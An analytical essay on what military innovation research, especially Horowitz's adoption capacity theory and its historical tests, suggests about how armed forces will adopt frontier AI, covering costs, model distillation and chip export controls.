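# What Military Innovation History Predicts About Frontier AI Adoption in National Security

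## What military innovation research studies

Military innovation research is a branch of security studies that tries to explain why some armed forces adopt new ways of fighting while others do not, and how those choices affect the balance of power between states. Most of its researchers are political scientists and historians. They commonly trace the field to 1984, when the political scientist Barry Posen published *The Sources of Military Doctrine*, a study of how Britain, France and Germany prepared for war in the 1920s and 1930s. *Military Innovation Studies* (Griffin, 2017) follows an earlier survey by Adam Grissom in grouping explanations by the factor they emphasize: relations between officers and civilian leaders, rivalry between the services, rivalry within a single service, or military culture, which a growing number of scholars study.

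In the past decade some of these scholars have turned to artificial intelligence, which has changed a good deal in that time. The version that matters most now is frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, such as the latest from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Armed forces have begun to adopt these models. Research on carriers, tanks and missiles is the largest body of evidence on how militaries handle new technology, although those weapons are very different from a chatbot.

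### Invention, adoption and diffusion

Invention means creating a new device or idea. Adoption means bringing it into regular use, which includes buying the device and making the necessary changes to training, organisation and doctrine (a force's official account of how it fights). Diffusion is the spread of a technology or practice between states or across the units of a single military.

The aircraft carrier diffused from Britain to the US and Japanese navies, and both adopted it more fully than its inventor had. The World's *Unmaking modern strategy* (2022) dates the British invention to HMS Furious in 1917, while Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) gives the date as 1918. The Royal Navy was then the world's best at using battleships, and it saw the carrier's aircraft as spotters for them. In the US Navy, aviators lobbied for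 a bigger role, the fleet ran experiments and war games, and the carrier became a mobile airfield. Japan's navy reached a similar conclusion. Horowitz thinks the United States could likewise lead in AI and still fall behind countries that reorganise around it better.

### What counts as a major innovation

Scholars acknowledge that they disagree about what counts as a military innovation. In a study for the US Navy, *Putting Innovation into Practice*, Lewis, Knoll and colleagues (2020) collected the competing definitions. They also reviewed 22 of their own research centre's publications on innovation and found that ten neither defined the term nor described what it meant.

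Most academic definitions of military innovation count only major changes. For Stephen Rosen, a service innovates when one of its main combat arms changes how it fights, or when the service creates a new combat arm. A rewritten manual does not count if the organisation still works as before. Owen Coté's definition requires a service to destroy or thoroughly redirect an important part of itself. Kimberly Zisk instead counted major changes in how planners conceive of and prepare for future war. Michael Horowitz, in his 2010 book *The Diffusion of Military Power*, asked whether an organisation's core competencies or the tasks of its ordinary soldiers had changed. A better rifle would not meet any of these definitions if soldiers carried and fired it just as they did the old one.

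The harder disagreement is over whether a change must improve results to count as innovation. In his 2006 review *The Future of Military Innovation Studies*, Grissom looked at which cases researchers had chosen to study and inferred a "tacit definition", roughly "a change in operational praxis that produces a significant increase in military effectiveness". Some later authors adopted this definition outright. It is practical because the people who read and fund this research want to know what wins battles, and it excludes reorganisations in name only.

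If a change counts as an innovation only once it has worked, researchers can't use the resulting cases to test whether innovation helps. Posen had already warned against assuming in advance that either innovation or stability is valuable, in a passage that Tuck (2023) quotes with approval. Horowitz deliberately left effectiveness out of his 2010 definition. In a 2022 article, he and Shira Pindyck counted a change in the conduct of warfare as an innovation if its makers meant it to increase a military's power, as The World reports. Lewis and colleagues compromised by defining innovation as a significant change "potentially" resulting in greater effectiveness, reasoning that a sound idea can fail in one set of conditions and succeed in another.

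Only the neutral definition is usable for AI. Nobody yet knows how frontier models will affect a force's performance in a major war, so a definition that required battlefield results would leave nothing to study. It would also obscure the possibility that adoption makes a force worse, which researchers' habit of picking successful cases already tends to obscure.

Officials often use the word "innovation" even more loosely. Lewis and colleagues examined innovation offices inside the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since 2025) and found that most existed to build or fund technology. This suggested to them that the department often treats innovation and buying new technology as the same thing. The terms were still unsettled enough in 2025 that Greenwalt's *Developing a Model of National Security Innovation* proposed a new taxonomy. The announcement of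 an AI contract is therefore evidence of buying, but only weak evidence of adoption.

### Peacetime innovation and wartime adaptation

Most researchers treat change in peacetime and change in war as different problems, because combat gives feedback that peace does not. A unit under fire learns within days whether a new tactic works, while peacetime planners have to guess who the enemy will be, where the war will happen and what the enemy will have come up with by then. Exercises and war games help, but planners design them, so they can reflect the same guesses. Even with the aircraft carrier, navies did not learn until the Second World War how much the reach of its aircraft mattered against battleships' guns.

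The US Marine Corps's adoption of amphibious assault, as Lewis and colleagues describe it, illustrates how slow peacetime innovation can be. In 1900 the Navy's General Board recommended that the Marines take on the defence of forward naval bases, the mission from which amphibious assault later grew. The Marines formed a battalion and held a landing exercise in 1901, but otherwise carried on as before. The Board tried again in 1909 and 1914, with little effect. The Marines made the mission a priority only in 1933, when General Douglas MacArthur proposed transferring them to the Army and their leaders needed an argument for staying separate. They created the Fleet Marine Force that year, published a landing manual in 1934 and began annual landing exercises in 1935, but still had no suitable boat. The design for one came from a lieutenant's sketch of a Japanese landing vessel he had seen in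 China in 1937. The Bureau of Ships filed the sketch under "some nut out in China", and a civilian boatbuilder did not obtain a copy until 1941.

War speeds all this up, but wartime changes often don't last. Theo Farrell uses the term "adaptation" for changes to strategy, forces or plans that a military makes in response to the pressures of a campaign. In Iraq and Afghanistan, the US military set up new intelligence cells to find high-value individuals, attached social scientists to combat units, bought mine-resistant vehicles and wrote a new counterinsurgency manual. Lewis and colleagues count only the counterinsurgency doctrine as a lasting institutional change.

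Successful improvisation may even make permanent change less likely. Griffin cites work by Sergio Catignani on the British army in Afghanistan which suggests that when junior units solve a problem well among themselves, their superiors feel less need for such change. Combat experience can also mislead. Small Wars Journal's *Contemporary American Military Innovation* warns that years of low-intensity conflict left the US military with misplaced confidence in innovations it had never tested against a capable opponent. To interpret a report that an AI tool "worked in combat", readers therefore also need to know who the opponent was and whether the force kept the tool afterwards.

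### What the evidence consists of

The field rests mainly on historical case studies. A researcher picks a change, such as interwar armour or the ballistic missile submarine, reads the archives, interviews any surviving participants, and traces who pushed for the change and who resisted it. Good case studies can reveal things no data set would. Dima Adamsky compared how three countries handled the precision weapons and sensors of the late Cold War. The United States built them, the Soviet Union was the first to recognise that they changed the character of war, and Israel was the first to use them in battle, though only in a narrow tactical way. Adamsky attributes these differences to the countries' strategic cultures.

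Statistical tests are scarce. Horowitz's 2010 book includes a model of how nuclear weapons spread, but few other well-known works attempt anything similar, partly because major innovations are rare and hard to count.

According to Griffin, almost all the research comes from serving or former officers, defence think tanks and academics with close ties to military education or defence policy. Horowitz, for example, took charge of a Pentagon office on emerging capabilities in 2022. *Organising Military Innovation* (Stott, Pendlebury and Tracey, 2025) adds that American examples dominate, and that insider status brings access but also vested interests and a bias towards research that militaries find useful. Griffin also complains that researchers rarely test the four families of explanation against one another to see which fails. Proponents present them as complements, which matters a lot for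 prediction because almost any outcome then fits at least one of them.

Horowitz and Pindyck have come closest to a full count of the cases this field studies. They gathered the works cited in two earlier surveys of the field and recorded how each work defined innovation and which examples it used. The 2020 version of their review covered 60 cases from 73 books and articles. Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, point out that electricity is not among them. The omission is surprising because radio, searchlights, submarine propulsion and naval fire control all came to depend on electricity, and people compare AI to electricity more often than to any other technology.

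Sixty cases is a respectable number, but they are not a random sample. Each was included because somebody thought the change worth writing about. Ideas that an army considered and quietly dropped are mostly missing, so the sample cannot show what share of promising technologies militaries end up adopting. The cases are also not very independent of one another, because many are American and several of the best-known studies cover the same two decades between the world wars. Most concern something fairly narrow, such as a weapon or a type of formation, with a recognisable beginning. A technology that spreads into everything over forty years is harder to write up as a single case.

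Such a sample can show which obstacles recur. If services in different countries and decades resisted the same kind of change, analysts can reasonably expect that reaction again and look for it early. The sample can also support a judgment that one use of AI will probably meet more resistance than another. It gives little basis for predicting dates or percentages, and it may mislead about how quickly militaries adopt a general-purpose technology, which, like electricity, has many uses and keeps improving. Ding and Dafoe try to fill this gap with a history of military electrification, which helps but adds only one technology to the sample.

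### Narrow AI, frontier AI and what militaries use them for

Militaries were using narrow AI well before the current models. Horowitz defines narrow AI as systems for deliberately constrained tasks, such as AlphaGo, which played the board game Go, and the version of IBM's Watson that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!* The best-known military example at the time was Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to develop algorithms that would pick out objects in drone video. An image recogniser of that sort cannot summarise a report or plan a convoy, so a military that wants AI for those tasks has to develop or buy another system.

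The same frontier model can draft a memo, translate an intercepted message, write software, compare intelligence reports and, with access to other programs, carry out a long series of steps by itself. Horowitz argued in 2018 that AI is more like electricity or the combustion engine than a weapon. His comparison, which then described a family of techniques, now comes close to describing a single product.

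Autonomous weapons and language models also fail differently. In *The Case for Caution*, Plummer (2025) recalls a test in which an autonomous weapon system's sensors failed to detect marines approaching inside a cardboard box. Language models, which had already spread through the Pentagon when Plummer wrote in December 2025, are more likely to make false statements confidently. A detection failure is at least easy to recognise once it has happened.

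Military uses of AI fall into three broad groups. Office work covers drafting, search, coding, personnel administration and much of logistics. Intelligence and targeting support covers sifting reports and images, and suggesting to a human what to look at or strike. Weapons control covers software that steers, aims or fires weapons, including software that directs drone swarms. Plummer, who wants the Pentagon to go slowly in reorganising itself around AI, is content for it to move fast on administration, logistics and data analysis, but not on fire control or the chain of steps that leads to a strike.

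The older definitions fit some of these groups better than others. A headquarters where every officer drafts with a language model has not innovated under Rosen's definition, because no combat arm fights differently. It might have under Horowitz's, if the tools change what ordinary personnel do all day. Weapons that select targets without a human could well meet both definitions. The case histories are therefore most relevant to weapons and least relevant to office work, for which the arrival of the computer is probably a better precedent than the aircraft carrier.

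Some military uses of AI are also easier to test in peacetime than others. An officer who asks a model to summarise a document can check the summary the same afternoon, so the old problem of peacetime guesswork hardly applies. It applies in full to a targeting aid, because nobody can check in peacetime how the aid will perform against an enemy who is jamming its sensors and feeding it decoys.

Horowitz's adoption capacity theory is the most developed starting point for predicting how armed forces will adopt frontier AI. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's summary of *The Diffusion of Military Power*, the theory holds that to adopt an innovation, a state needs both the money to buy or build it and the organisational capacity to change how it recruits, trains or operates.

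## Adoption capacity theory and its historical tests

Horowitz took the core of the theory from business research. Clayton Christensen studied makers of disk drives, and Rebecca Henderson studied makers of the machines that print circuits onto silicon. Both found that leading firms were good at gradual improvements but often did badly when a new product required them to work differently. In *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations* (2010), Horowitz argues that armed organisations have the same trouble. Their expertise in an old way of fighting keeps them from seeing the promise of a new one, and it gives many of their members a reason to resist.

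Researchers who study how economic policies spread mostly ask whether a government wants a policy, and assume that it can carry out the policies it wants. Horowitz thinks this assumption fails for armed forces, which may want an innovation and still be unable to adopt it.

### Financial intensity and organisational capital

Financial intensity is the money and other resources an actor must mobilise to adopt an innovation. According to the Yale Review of International Studies' *Book Review*, it depends mainly on unit cost and is lower when the technology also has civilian uses, as frontier AI does.

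Organisational capital is harder to pin down. Horowitz calls it a "virtual stockpile of change assets", meaning whatever in a force's doctrine, education and training allows it to change how it fights. Business researchers estimate a company's organisational capital by subtracting its physical assets from its stock-market value. An army has no share price, so Horowitz uses three indicators:

- **Critical task focus** is how narrowly a force defines its job, which Horowitz judges from internal documents. The US Army in Vietnam treated overwhelming firepower almost as the job itself. This led to search-and-destroy missions and body counts, and made counterinsurgency harder to adopt. The US Marine Corps defines its purpose more broadly.
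- **Experimentation** is how much a force spends on trying out new ways of fighting, which he takes from budgets.
- **Organisational age** is the time since the state last changed regime or lost a major war. Older organisations have more layers of decision and more people who can veto a change. A defeat resets the clock.

Horowitz judges how much organisational capital an innovation demands by looking at how much its first user had. This is unreliable because one case is not enough to tell which of the organisation's traits the innovation needed and which were incidental.

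The theory applies from what Horowitz calls the demonstration point, when a first mover's actions make an innovation's full potential reasonably clear to others. For the atomic bomb, this was the bombing of Hiroshima. Other states can then adopt the innovation, develop a counter to it, ally with another state or stay neutral. The more money or organisational change an innovation requires, the more slowly it spreads and the less likely a state is to attempt it. A state that does attempt it succeeds if it has more money and organisational capital than the innovation requires. Horowitz accepts that threats, geography and domestic politics also affect what each state decides.

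### Four combinations of demands

In the MIT lecture slides *Emerging Technology + International Security*, Lin-Greenberg (2024) sorts innovations by the two demands. The table follows that scheme and adds what non-adopters tend to do.

| Money needed | Organisational change needed | Who adopts, and how fast | Who gains power | What non-adopters tend to do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Almost anyone who wants to; fast | The first mover, briefly and not by much | Few need an alternative | Chemical weapons |
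| High | Low | Rich states; medium | Existing powers | Ally with a state that has it | Nuclear weapons |
| Low | High | Flexible organisations, rich or poor; medium | Newer and smaller actors | Keep to older methods | Blitzkrieg, suicide bombing |
| High | High | A few rich and flexible states; slow | The first mover, for a long time | Counter it, ally, or leave the contest | Carrier warfare |

First-mover advantage, the benefit of adopting before rivals, lasts longer when an innovation requires a lot of organisational change, because rivals can raise money for equipment faster than they can retrain an officer corps. Horowitz also expects late adopters to face lower barriers than the pioneers did, which gives them an advantage once they catch up.

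The theory also implies that innovations that spread slowly can shorten wars, because they leave one side much stronger, and that those that spread quickly can make wars more intense, because both sides have them. Horowitz also thinks conflict becomes more likely when an innovation puts the richest states at a disadvantage because their bureaucracies are too rigid to adopt it.

### The aircraft carrier

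The aircraft carrier is the best case for the organisational half of the theory, because money cannot easily explain the navies' different results. Britain, the United States and Japan all built carriers between the world wars. Military Strategy Magazine's *War on the Waves* notes that their navies had similar technological opportunities in aviation but differed in their institutional capacity to use them. The Royal Navy began with a lead but failed to adapt its command structure and doctrine. Van Tol (1997), in *Military Innovation and Carrier Aviation*, also judges that the move to carrier aviation succeeded in the US Navy and was "rather less successful" in the Royal Navy.

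The difference lay in what each navy wanted the carrier to do. The Royal Navy used carrier aircraft to spot for battleships. This was a sustaining use, one that improves an existing way of working, because the big guns still decided the battle. The American and Japanese navies wanted a mobile airfield whose aircraft would sink ships themselves. This was a disruptive use, and it threatened the battleship's place and the careers that depended on it.

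Even the US Navy did not finish shifting from battleships to carriers in peacetime. Another article in Military Strategy Magazine describes how, after the Battle of Midway in June 1942, the Navy cancelled its planned Montana class of battleships and built only the four battleships already under construction. By then, about 25 years after the carrier was introduced, aircraft had become the main weapon at sea, and the "gun club" of battleship officers lost its dominance.

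Albert Chavez, reviewing Horowitz's book in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, writes that a number of states acquired aircraft carriers after the Second World War but very few mastered fighting with them. Most naval powers stopped competing, aligned themselves with the United States, or invested in submarines and anti-ship missiles, since countering carriers was much cheaper than learning to use them.

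Part of this result may come from how Horowitz defines success. The Yale Review of International Studies argues that his threshold for adopting carrier warfare is close to owning an American-style carrier group. France's somewhat smaller *Charles de Gaulle* then counts as a failure, although France operates it effectively. A scale from partial to full adoption would describe such cases better than a yes or no. It would also better describe a military that uses AI heavily in its offices but hardly at all in combat.

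The indicators also explain less here than one would hope. If age means the time since a lost major war or a change of regime, Japan was young, because its imperial government dated from 1868. But the United States and Britain were both old, so age cannot explain why their navies diverged. The theory has to explain that difference by critical task focus and experimentation, and a historian who already knows which navy succeeded can easily find a narrow focus in the one that didn't. Explanations based on promotion, service rivalry and culture fit the same events.

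### Battleships and nuclear weapons

Horowitz uses the battleship to show how an innovation can weaken the position of the country that introduces it. In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, the first all-big-gun battleship. It was so much better than earlier battleships that it devalued them all, including Britain's own large fleet. Germany had less to replace. According to Chavez, Horowitz argues that this helped newer naval powers such as Germany, which were inferior at first, gain on Britain. Horowitz rates battlefleets as requiring a medium amount of money and organisational change, and finds that they spread as the theory predicts. He treats torpedo boats and submarines, which appeared in the same period, as a separate innovation.

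The case illustrates the late adopter's edge but does not show that it is decisive. Germany narrowed the gap and never closed it.

Nuclear weapons test the financial half of the theory. They cost an enormous amount to develop but required relatively little change in how armed forces were organised, and even a crude bomb gives a state great power. Horowitz argues that the cost kept most states out and widened the gap between the major powers and everyone else. Many states that could have built a bomb instead relied on the United States and accepted alliance obligations in return. He also expects the barrier to fall as knowledge spreads and more scientists gain nuclear experience. A poorer state can spread the expense over many years, which it can't do with a battleship, and still end up with a weapon that matters.

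North Korea fits the last of these points, but it is hard to explain with any theory that starts from wealth. According to the Yale Review of International Studies, North Korea acquired the bomb despite having one of the world's poorest economies, while South Korea abandoned its programme once it came under American nuclear protection. The two countries differed in how badly each thought it needed the weapon. States also choose how much to spend on defence, typically between 1% and 10% of national income, so their financial capacity depends partly on how threatened they feel.

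Horowitz answers that threats may predict which states try to adopt an innovation but not which ones succeed. He claims only that capacity is necessary, not sufficient. This defence is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because a capable state that doesn't adopt the innovation no longer counts against it.

### Suicide bombing and the test on 233 groups

The suicide bombing chapter is the theory's main statistical test, though its subject seems remote from national militaries. It is useful to researchers because there are many militant groups to compare and money hardly matters. A common estimate puts the materials for one bomb at $150, so if some groups still fail to adopt the tactic, the obstacle is presumably something other than money.

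Horowitz argues that the obstacle to adopting suicide bombing is organisational. Militant groups traditionally train members to evade capture and withstand interrogation, which is useless for someone who will die in the attack. A group that adopts the tactic has to recruit differently and persuade people to accept certain death. It also loses whatever expertise the attackers had.

The Provisional Irish Republican Army (PIRA), which began its campaign in 1969, never adopted suicide bombing. Its own documents listed its members' safety as one test of a successful operation. Fatah, a Palestinian group with long experience of other kinds of attack, adopted suicide bombing years after its younger rivals Hamas and Islamic Jihad.

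For the statistical test, Horowitz began with 823 groups active between 1968 and 2006. He dropped those that had carried out only one attack or had killed nobody, partly to exclude groups that existed only on paper. This left 233, of which 41 had used suicide attacks. He measured each group's age as 2006 minus the year it formed, and used logistic regression, a method that estimates how each factor changes the odds of a yes-or-no outcome. In the simplest version,

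log(p / (1 − p)) = −0.407 − 0.066 × age,

where p is the probability that a group adopted the tactic. Each extra year lowers the odds by about 6%. The equation gives a probability of about 38% for a group formed in 2005, 14% for one formed in 1985 and 5% for one formed in 1969. The effect shrank somewhat but remained statistically significant when Horowitz added the groups' motives, their locations and their links to Al Qaeda.

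The result weakened when he let the effect of age differ between religious and other groups. Among religious groups, the estimated probability was 50–60% in a group's first five years, 27% by year 15 and 15% by year 22. Among the others, it never exceeded 7.5%, and age made no significant difference. So the statistical support for the theory comes from 75 religious groups, 69 of them Islamic.

Horowitz's explanation is that religious networks gave groups access to know-how. Flexibility helped only if a group had someone to learn from. Al Qaeda sent some of its commanders to learn from Hezbollah, the Lebanese group whose suicide bombings had made the tactic famous in the early 1980s. Hezbollah apparently also trained Hamas members whom Israel had deported to Lebanon in 1992.

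The Tamil Tigers of Sri Lanka do not fit this pattern well. They were not a religious group, yet they carried out 191 suicide attacks between 1981 and 2003, nearly as many as all Middle Eastern groups together. Horowitz points out that the group was young when the tactic appeared, had trained abroad and probably had a broad view of its task. This explanation is plausible, but it was added afterwards, since the regression did not measure critical task focus.

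### The dispute with Andrea and Mauro Gilli

Gilli and Gilli reanalysed the data a few years later in *The spread of military innovations* (2014) and concluded that the case no longer supported the theory once they corrected problems in the research design. Horowitz replied in January 2015. In *Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz's "Adoption Capacity and the Spread of Suicide Bombing"* (2015), Gilli and Gilli quoted his replies and answered them point by point.

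Gilli and Gilli disagreed with Horowitz about whether a group's age was the right thing to measure. They used size instead, because Christensen had written about the difficulties of large firms, not old ones, and had described young firms that failed and old ones that coped. They read the theory as predicting that large groups would adopt less, but when they sorted groups into four size bands, they found that size had either no effect on adoption or a positive one. Horowitz answered that they had misunderstood him. He had drawn on a wider literature, particularly Henderson's work, and had no theoretical reason to expect size to matter. He also argued that their bands were too coarse, since one of them put a group of 100 together with a group of 1,000.

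Gilli and Gilli replied that Henderson had also blamed size, and that a footnote in Horowitz's own article suggested that data, if anyone could get them, might show that size reduces adoption. The footnote does suggest this, but the main text says that size is less likely to affect the adoption of disruptive innovations. The two sides are about even on this point, though their dispute shows how loosely the theory defines what makes an organisation flexible.

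The objection to how Horowitz calculated age is more damaging. He counted every group's age up to 2006, so his measure reflects when a group formed rather than how long it had to grow bureaucratic. A group that formed in 1983 and collapsed within a year scored 23, while one that formed in 2005 and lasted just as long scored 1. Of the 41 adopters, 18 formed after September 11, 2001, when the tactic was famous and the "war on terror" was creating new groups that may have wanted to use it from the start. Gilli and Gilli argue that the correlation may therefore reflect the period rather than the flexibility of young organisations.

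Horowitz replied that the starting date was what he meant to capture. He said the theory's core prediction is that groups formed before the tactic appeared in 1981 should adopt it less often than groups formed afterwards, because the older groups already had settled habits. He also tried another measure of age, controlled for each group's last year of activity and dropped groups that had disappeared before 1987. Gilli and Gilli welcomed these tests as a way to address another problem, that some groups had hardly any chance to see the tactic used, but said the tests still could not distinguish flexible groups from groups created by the circumstances of the time.

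Horowitz had partly anticipated this in 2010 by listing how old groups were when they first used the tactic. Most were young, even in the early years. But the list includes only adopters, and if most militant groups are young, most adopters will be young too, regardless of how age affects adoption.

The remaining objection is that some groups may not have wanted to use suicide attacks. Horowitz had assumed that militant groups, which face a constant threat of extinction, all had an interest in the tactic. Under that assumption, a group that never used it appears to have been unable to, even if it was unwilling. Gilli and Gilli proposed that groups turn to suicide attacks when their enemy is too well armed for ordinary ones. They measured this by the number of tanks and other armoured vehicles per hundred soldiers in the enemy's army. Groups facing more mechanised armies were more likely to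 adopt the tactic. With this measure included, the effect of a group's age was no longer significant at the 5% level in seven of nine models.

According to Gilli and Gilli, Horowitz did not address the assumption itself. He criticised their measure:

- **Targets.** Suicide attacks mostly hit fixed places such as bases and police stations, and sometimes city buses, so the number of tanks tells us little. Gilli and Gilli answered that 76.7% of attacks were on security or political targets, which are usually well protected, and that an army with more armoured vehicles can also use them to guard buildings.
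- **Dates.** The vehicle data end in 2001, just before the tactic's most prominent decade. They replied that later figures would mislead, because several countries raised military spending in response to suicide attacks.
- **Cause and effect.** Terrorism is a weapon of the weak in any case, so strong armies will naturally face more of it. They pointed out that 192 of the 233 groups never used suicide attacks, and that their result held when they used vehicle numbers from 1981, before the tactic spread, and when they controlled for national wealth.

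They also argued that errors in a rough measure would make its effect look smaller. This is true of random errors, but the argument doesn't address the possibility that the vehicle count stood in for some other trait of the countries, which is closer to what Horowitz suspected.

Gilli and Gilli make the stronger argument about what the 2010 test can show, but they did not show that organisational age has no effect. The result may have missed the 5% significance level only because 41 adopters are too few to detect a modest effect. They concluded only that the evidence from suicide bombing is insufficient to support the theory and possibly contradicts it. They also praised Horowitz's other three cases and said that organisational problems do slow the spread of drone warfare.

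Later work partly supports both sides. Goldenberg (2023), in *Industrialized Martyrdom*, followed 140 armed groups year by year from 1998 to 2012. Older groups and groups that had adopted the tactic late in their existence carried out fewer suicide attacks, roughly as Horowitz would expect. Groups carried out more attacks when the state they were fighting had more troops, as Gilli and Gilli would expect. Goldenberg measured how much groups used the tactic, not whether they adopted it, so the results do not settle the original question. Braun and Genkin (2014), in *Cultural Resonance and the Diffusion of Suicide Bombings*, offer another explanation, that collectivist cultures make attackers easier to recruit.

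### How much of the theory survives

The distinction between having a technology and being able to fight with it is the part of adoption capacity theory that holds up best. The history of the aircraft carrier strongly supports it, since three navies with similar equipment got different results, and the dispute over suicide bombing does not affect it. The distinction is useful for predicting where adoption will stall, but not for how long.

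The claim about money also holds fairly well as a tendency. High costs slowed the spread of nuclear weapons and carriers, and many states found cheaper ways to respond. But a state that feels sufficiently threatened will pay, and the price may fall.

The claim that older organisations adopt less has much weaker support. The Yale Review of International Studies points out that an old organisation may have survived precisely because it adapts well. With age in doubt, the theory relies more on critical task focus and experimentation, which the statistical test did not include. The theory also risks circular reasoning if a military is judged to have organisational capital because it adopted an innovation, and that capital is then used to explain the adoption. Horowitz recognised this risk and called for measuring capacity before an innovation appears.

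His predictions about who gains power rest on a handful of cases, and the expectation that late adopters will have an easier time is disputed. The Diplomat's *Is China's Path to Military Parity With the US Through Intellectual Property Theft Doomed?* (2019) reports a later argument by the Gillis that advanced weapons have become harder to copy because they now require such a complex industrial base. If so, first-mover advantage may be growing. That argument concerns sophisticated military hardware and may not hold for software that a state can buy or download.

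Anyone using the theory to forecast AI adoption would therefore do well to ignore age. They could instead assess how broadly a force defines its job and how much it spends on experiments, and record those judgments before finding out what it has adopted.

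## What frontier AI costs and who controls the supply

Money is the easier of the theory's two demands to estimate for frontier AI, but the amount is very different for making a model and for using one. To make a model, a company trains it by running huge amounts of text and other data through thousands of chips, a cost it pays once per model. Usage means running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task, and the customer pays for that each time.

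### Training costs and usage costs

*The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) puts the cost of computing for one frontier model at hundreds of millions of dollars, and the cost of the trial and error behind new capabilities at billions. Elbaum also reports that companies release new frontier models every four to six months. A defence ministry that wanted to train its own would have to keep paying at that pace, which makes training about as exclusive as carrier warfare.

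Using a model is far cheaper than training one. Horowitz pointed out in 2018 that a finished algorithm needs much less computing power to run than it took to train. The developer can also spread the cost of training over all its customers, so an army that buys access pays only a small share of it.

The Pentagon's first large contracts for frontier AI show how small that sliver is. In the summer of 2025 it signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. WinBuzzer's *Pentagon Clears 8 AI Firms for Classified IL6/IL7 Networks* (2026) gives the defence budget request for 2026 as $961.6 billion, so even if the Pentagon had spent the full $800 million in a single year, it would have come to about 0.08% of that request. Google's parent company, Alphabet, told investors in October 2025 that it expected capital spending of $91–93 billion that year, mostly on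 servers and data centres. At that rate, it spends $800 million in a little over three days.

These figures are ceilings on four contracts. They exclude the Pentagon's spending on models it reaches through other contractors' software, and on secure data centres, testing and staff. Even if the full bill were ten times as high, it would still be under 1% of the budget.

Running frontier AI at scale can get expensive because a model that works by itself for hours uses far more computing than one that answers a question. A state that wants thousands of such models running at once needs either a lot of chips or a company willing to rent them out. For ordinary office work, though, money is hardly an obstacle. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), one US official estimated that 20 minutes with a privately paid subscription to Anthropic's model,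 Claude, replaced four hours of work on government systems. This is only one person's estimate, but the official attributed the difference to an organisational obstacle, since the government platform did not let users build agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) or connect the model to their email.

### Horowitz's two scenarios

When Horowitz applied the theory to AI in 2018, nobody knew whether its most important military uses would come from commercial products, so he described two possible futures.

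In one of Horowitz's scenarios, companies chase profits, rivals in other countries copy them, and researchers publish much of their work, so the technology spreads quickly and early leads fade. Horowitz thought that companies in Brazil, Germany, Japan and Singapore might become leaders or fast followers. Everyone's algorithms would be about equally good, so armed forces would compete on how many systems they had and how well they organised around them. The comparison is with the Battle of France in 1940, when both sides had tanks, radios and aircraft, but the Germans had a better idea of how to combine them.

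In the other case, the decisive military uses have no civilian counterpart. Horowitz's main example is software that coordinates a whole battle at machine speed. Even image recognition, which businesses also use, might in war need special protection against jamming, hacking and decoys. A rival could then catch up only through espionage or by guessing how a system works from what it visibly does, so whoever moved first would keep the advantage for longer. The major powers might overtake one another, but most other states would fall behind them.

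Horowitz also worried that, even as a commercial technology, AI "could help the rich get richer" if only the wealthiest companies and countries could afford the computing hardware needed to train it.

The Pentagon now runs versions of ordinary commercial models on its classified networks, which fits the first scenario. But the field of leaders is much narrower than that scenario implied. The strongest public models in December 2026 come from three American companies, and their closest competitors are mostly Chinese. According to Elbaum, the United States controls roughly three-quarters of the world's high-end computing capacity for AI and China 15%. The separate worry about computing power has therefore been a better guide to who makes frontier models than the commercial scenario, which is a better guide to who can use them. Public evidence does not yet show whether battle-management software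 will stay exclusive to a few militaries.

### Open models, copying and chip controls

How long a lead lasts depends partly on how fast others can get a model that is nearly as good. The simplest way is to download an open-weight model. Its developer has published its weights, the numbers that training produced, and anyone with suitable hardware can run it. The best open-weight models are Chinese and trail the strongest American models by some months. A state that downloads one pays nothing for training and does not need the developer's permission to keep using it.

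Distillation is a way of copying a model whose weights are secret. The copier sends many questions to the stronger model, the "teacher", collects the answers, and trains a weaker "student" model to produce similar ones. The student learns from finished answers, which takes much less computing than finding the same patterns in raw data. The copier needs access only to the teacher's outputs, which companies sell to the public.

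Elbaum illustrates the savings from distillation with a 2023 Stanford project that produced a capable student model for $600, compared with $82,000 to train Meta's Llama model. The comparison overstates the savings because the Stanford team started from Llama and trained it further on answers from an OpenAI model, so the $600 was in addition to the $82,000 Meta had already spent.

There is better evidence that companies distil frontier models in practice. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to send Claude millions of queries. Anthropic is an interested party, and a count of queries doesn't show how much the developers gained from them. Elbaum thinks it "highly likely" that distillation explains a significant part of China's progress, mainly because Chinese companies have too little computing power to have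 done it all themselves. That is an argument by elimination, and more efficient training methods could also explain some of the progress.

The gap between the top American and Chinese models on Arena, a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, shrank from 17% in 2023 to 2.7%, according to figures Elbaum takes from Stanford's 2026 AI Index. These votes probably understate the difference, since two models can give equally pleasant short answers and still perform very differently on a long technical task.

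The United States has tried to slow China down by banning exports of high-end chips since 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent time on Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is meant to stop this by requiring licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, 2026, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...*). The Business Times (2026), in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses access to chips abroad entirely.

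It is too early to judge the rule's effect. If Moonshot is right, its best model would be about a year old when it released the next, while American companies would have released two or three new ones. That would revive something like Horowitz's richer-get-richer outcome for training. It would do little about models already public, and chip controls cannot stop a company from collecting another model's answers.

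For a military, the copying delay is only part of the sum. Call the time between a technology's becoming available and its effective use by a force the adoption lag. Then, roughly,

military lead = copying delay + rival's adoption lag − own adoption lag.

A commercial lead in frontier AI may not turn into a military one, because armed forces also need time to put a model to use. Suppose a rival needs six months to match a new American model. If each country's armed forces take a year to put their model to use, the United States keeps its six-month lead. If the rival's forces take only six months, the military lead disappears, although American companies are still ahead. These numbers are invented, and real forces will replace models before they have finished learning to use them.

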